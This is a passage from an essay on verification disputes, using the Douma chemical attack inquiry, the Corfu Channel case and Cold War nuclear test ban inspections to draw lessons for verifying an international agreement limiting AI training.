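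### Douma

Over Douma, a suburb of Damascus, governments disputed both the investigators' honesty and the meaning of the evidence. The dispute began with an argument about who could investigate. From 2015 a joint team from the UN and the OPCW had a mandate to identify who was behind chemical attacks in Syria. On 24 October 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of that mandate. Two days later the team blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed two more attempts to renew the mandate in November, and the team closed.

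When chlorine gas killed 43 people in Douma on 7 April 2018, no international body had a mandate to name the attacker. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian chemical weapons sites a week later based on their own assessments, before OPCW inspectors reached the scene. That June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify attackers. Russia, China and Syria were among the 24 opposed.

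#### Staging and leaks

According to the Bangkok Post, Syria suggested either that rebels and rescue workers had brought in dead bodies and filmed them or that a strike had hit an Islamist chemical weapons factory. These explanations are hard to reconcile because only the second would involve poison gas, and in large amounts.

In its final report, in March 2019, the OPCW's fact-finding mission found that chlorine had probably been the weapon, but it had no mandate to name a culprit. Later that year, leaked documents showed that some people at the OPCW had disagreed with the report. According to one engineering assessment, somebody had probably placed the two gas cylinders by hand rather than dropping them from a helicopter. An inquiry found that two former employees had exaggerated their part in the investigation and deliberately broken confidentiality.

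The inquiry did not settle whether the engineering argument was correct, because its author could have broken the rules and still been right. That required more work on the cylinders. The IIT ran drop trials, modelled the cylinders' paths and the spread of the gas, and considered other ways the cylinders could have got to where they were found. It also reviewed more than 19,000 files, 66 witness statements and data from 70 samples. It asked for evidence to support the staging theories and received nothing concrete.

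In January 2023 the IIT reported reasonable grounds to believe that at least one Syrian air force helicopter had dropped both cylinders. One had released chlorine into a building where the 43 victims died, and the other had crashed into an empty apartment. Anyone staging this would have had to produce matching damage, chemical traces and symptoms at short notice during a bombardment.

Syria's foreign ministry replied that the report "lacks scientific proof", according to DW. Robinson argues in *The Continuing Deception Over the Douma Alleged Chemical Weapons Attack* that the report contains the same anomalies the dissenters had pointed out, and that its conclusion is therefore untenable. New Lines Magazine's *A Notorious Syria Conspiracy Theory Is Definitively Debunked* says the report demolishes claims that the attack was staged. After President Assad's government fell in December 2024,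 medics who had treated victims told AFP that his security services had pressured them into denying the attack.

The evidence for a helicopter attack is much stronger than the evidence for staging. But if the OPCW's 2019 report had included the dissenting assessment and explained why other experts rejected it, critics could not have presented the leak as proof of a cover-up. A body that investigates AI incidents will also have members who disagree, and it should publish the dissenters' reasons with its own.

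#### Who acts on a finding

Fernando Arias, the OPCW's head, said after the 2023 report that it was now up to the international community to act, according to Arab News' *Syrian regime guilty of chemical attack on Douma, weapons watchdog concludes*. The OPCW's members had already suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, by 87 votes to 15, after the IIT's findings on earlier attacks. The UN Security Council can impose sanctions on any country, but Russia can veto them. A US-Chinese agreement on AI would have the same weakness, because both countries have vetoes. Unless they agreed to accept somebody else's decision, each would have to judge the other's compliance for itself.

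### Refused access and missing logs

The IIT reached its conclusion without visiting Douma, because Syria did not let it in. Such a refusal looks suspicious, and so does a host's statement that it no longer has the logs. In 1949, the International Court of Justice gave the most important ruling on what a court may infer from such gaps.

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove directly that Albania had laid the mines or known about them. The International Court of Justice held that Albania's control of its waters did not by itself prove that it knew about the mines or shift the burden of proof to it. But the court said that because such control makes direct proof hard to get, the victim may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, as long as the inferences leave no room for reasonable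 doubt.

Albania had kept a close watch on the channel, and naval experts who visited the coast reported that lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines there. The court concluded, by 11 votes to 5, that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. It did not determine who had laid them. Britain blamed Yugoslavia, partly on the word of a former Yugoslav naval officer, but the court required more certainty for such a serious charge.

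Britain also withheld evidence, citing naval secrecy when it refused to hand over orders about the ships' passage. The court drew no conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. A state that conceals its records therefore has less to fear from the judgment than people sometimes suppose.

#### Applying the ruling to AI

An accuser might argue as follows after an AI incident:

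1. The host alone controls the servers and logs that would show what happened.
2. If the host were innocent, its logs would probably show this, and it would hand them over to end the suspicion.
3. The host refuses to hand them over, or says that they are gone.
4. The logs would therefore probably have incriminated the host.

The second premise is weaker, because an innocent host may have other secrets to protect or may have lost its logs through routine deletion. It may also know less about its servers than Albania knew about the channel. Ships laying mines were visible from the shore, but a cloud company with thousands of customers does not normally see what each is doing.

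Suppose 90% of guilty hosts would refuse access, but so would 60% of innocent ones. The refusal then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and would raise a 30% suspicion to 39%. A duty to keep logs could change this. If an agreement required hosts to preserve them on separate equipment, perhaps only 5% of innocent hosts would lose them, compared with 50% of guilty ones. The ratio would be 10, and the same 30% suspicion would rise to 81%. (These percentages are invented.)

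American civil courts draw a similar distinction. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to the party that should have preserved them only if that party meant to deprive its opponent of them. An AI agreement could be stricter and treat any loss of records as itself a violation, with a modest penalty. The verifier would then not have to prove what the missing logs contained, and an honest host would have a reason to keep good backups.

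Syria had such a duty, since both the chemical weapons treaty and a Security Council resolution required it to cooperate. The IIT said it regretted Syria's refusal but based its conclusions on the evidence it had. SWP goes further in the Chinese case and thinks Beijing's failure to offer a convincing alternative explanation strengthens the American charge. That failure deserves only a little weight, because China may not be able to prove the tremor was natural even if it was. But China could publish recordings from its own stations near Lop Nur, and it has not helped its case by withholding data before. PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* cites a 2020 American complaint that China had blocked the CTBTO's access to its seismic sensors.

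### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the Americans asked for seven. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that summer did not ban underground tests.

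Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year, ten of them nuclear tests, and inspectors chose at random which to visit. Three visits would have had a 27% chance of finding at least one test, and seven would have had a 53% chance. Real inspectors would have done better by picking the most suspicious tremors. Seismologists could help calculate these probabilities, but Kennedy had to judge whether a 27% chance of exposure would deter Khrushchev, and Khrushchev had to judge how much four more visits would help American spies.

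Following Nancy Gallagher's history of the politics of nuclear verification, Daley uses the episode to argue that adequate verification is a political settlement. On this view, technical evidence limits which positions are reasonable, because instruments have known detection limits and methods of cheating have drawbacks. But politicians decide how much of the remaining risk to accept, and some exaggerate it because they oppose the treaty for other reasons. During the test ban debates, opponents assumed that decoupling would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity and contain the radioactive gas.

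In the 1980s, for example, the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) explain in *The Politics of Verification* that American formulas for estimating the size of an explosion relied mainly on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground absorbs much of the seismic energy. The rock under the main Soviet site carried the waves better, so Soviet tests looked larger than they were. American scientists had known about this kind of error since 1965, when an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska looked like 300 kilotons. With the best available correction, the Soviet results were consistent with keeping to the limit.

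van der Vink and Paine wanted a complete test ban and had a side in this argument, but the Alaskan figures support them on the science. They conclude that officials who wanted to continue testing presented manageable uncertainty as a fatal flaw.

#### Daley's feedback loop

Daley worries that hosts will release less data as their rivals' AI improves. That would leave the verifier less certain, and opponents of an agreement can use this uncertainty to demand a higher standard of proof. Meeting that standard requires more access, which makes the host more afraid of exposing its secrets, so it restricts its data further. Each gain in training efficiency also gives opponents a new reason to call a limit on operations unverifiable.

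Governments have broken out of similar loops. The United States demanded very intrusive inspections during the INF negotiations. When the Soviet Union began to accept them in 1987, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors could also visit sensitive American sites, so the United States reduced its demands. The two sides then agreed on inspections that worked for 13 years. Reciprocity helped, because each government had to accept whatever standard it set for the other.

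### What agreed tests can settle

Scientists can narrow these disputes if they work on them before anyone makes an accusation. From 1976 the Group of Scientific Experts, seismologists from both Cold War blocs and neutral countries, met in Geneva to design a monitoring system for a nuclear test ban that did not yet exist. They exchanged data in large trials in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995, and negotiators built much of their work into the 1996 treaty. Daley accepts the group as evidence that shared testing can come before political agreement, though agreement took two decades.

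Their work is one reason the dispute over Lop Nur is so narrow. Without a shared network, Beijing could have called the recording an American invention. Now the argument is about what caused two small tremors. Everyone can study them, and both sides can see that the tremors were far below the size the system was built to identify.

Joint measurements also helped with the Threshold Test Ban. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear explosion at the other country's test site, and the two governments exchanged data on past tests. They could then correct their estimates using explosions of known size. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in 1990.

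Despite this technical success, the US Senate rejected the comprehensive treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. SWP lists doubts about verification among the reasons, along with concern about the reliability of American weapons. Better seismology could resolve only the doubts about verification.

Gallagher and Daley are right that a political decision sets the standard of proof, but agreed tests can make it much harder to change that standard after the fact. For a limit on AI training, governments could specify in advance the smallest undeclared run the system must detect, the required chance of detecting it, how quickly it must be detected, and how many false alarms they will tolerate. They could also agree what happens at each level of suspicion, so that an unexplained gap in the records leads first to questions and then, if necessary, to an inspection.

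Daley wants researchers to test possible ways of cheating against assumptions that both sides accepted beforehand. The researchers would disclose their funding and let others repeat the work. A panel that both governments trust would handle the most sensitive tests and publish only its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. If either government stopped trusting the panel, the arrangement would fail. AI also changes too fast for a group that takes 20 years, so the tests would have to be short and the parties would have to update them regularly.

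On 30 September 2026 the United States set off chemical explosives in a tunnel in Nevada to improve its ability to detect decoupled tests, according to *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (Singh, 2026). The results may help American analysts reinterpret the 2020 signal, but they would persuade more people in Beijing if Chinese seismologists had put their own instruments in the tunnel, as Soviet scientists did in Nevada in 1988.
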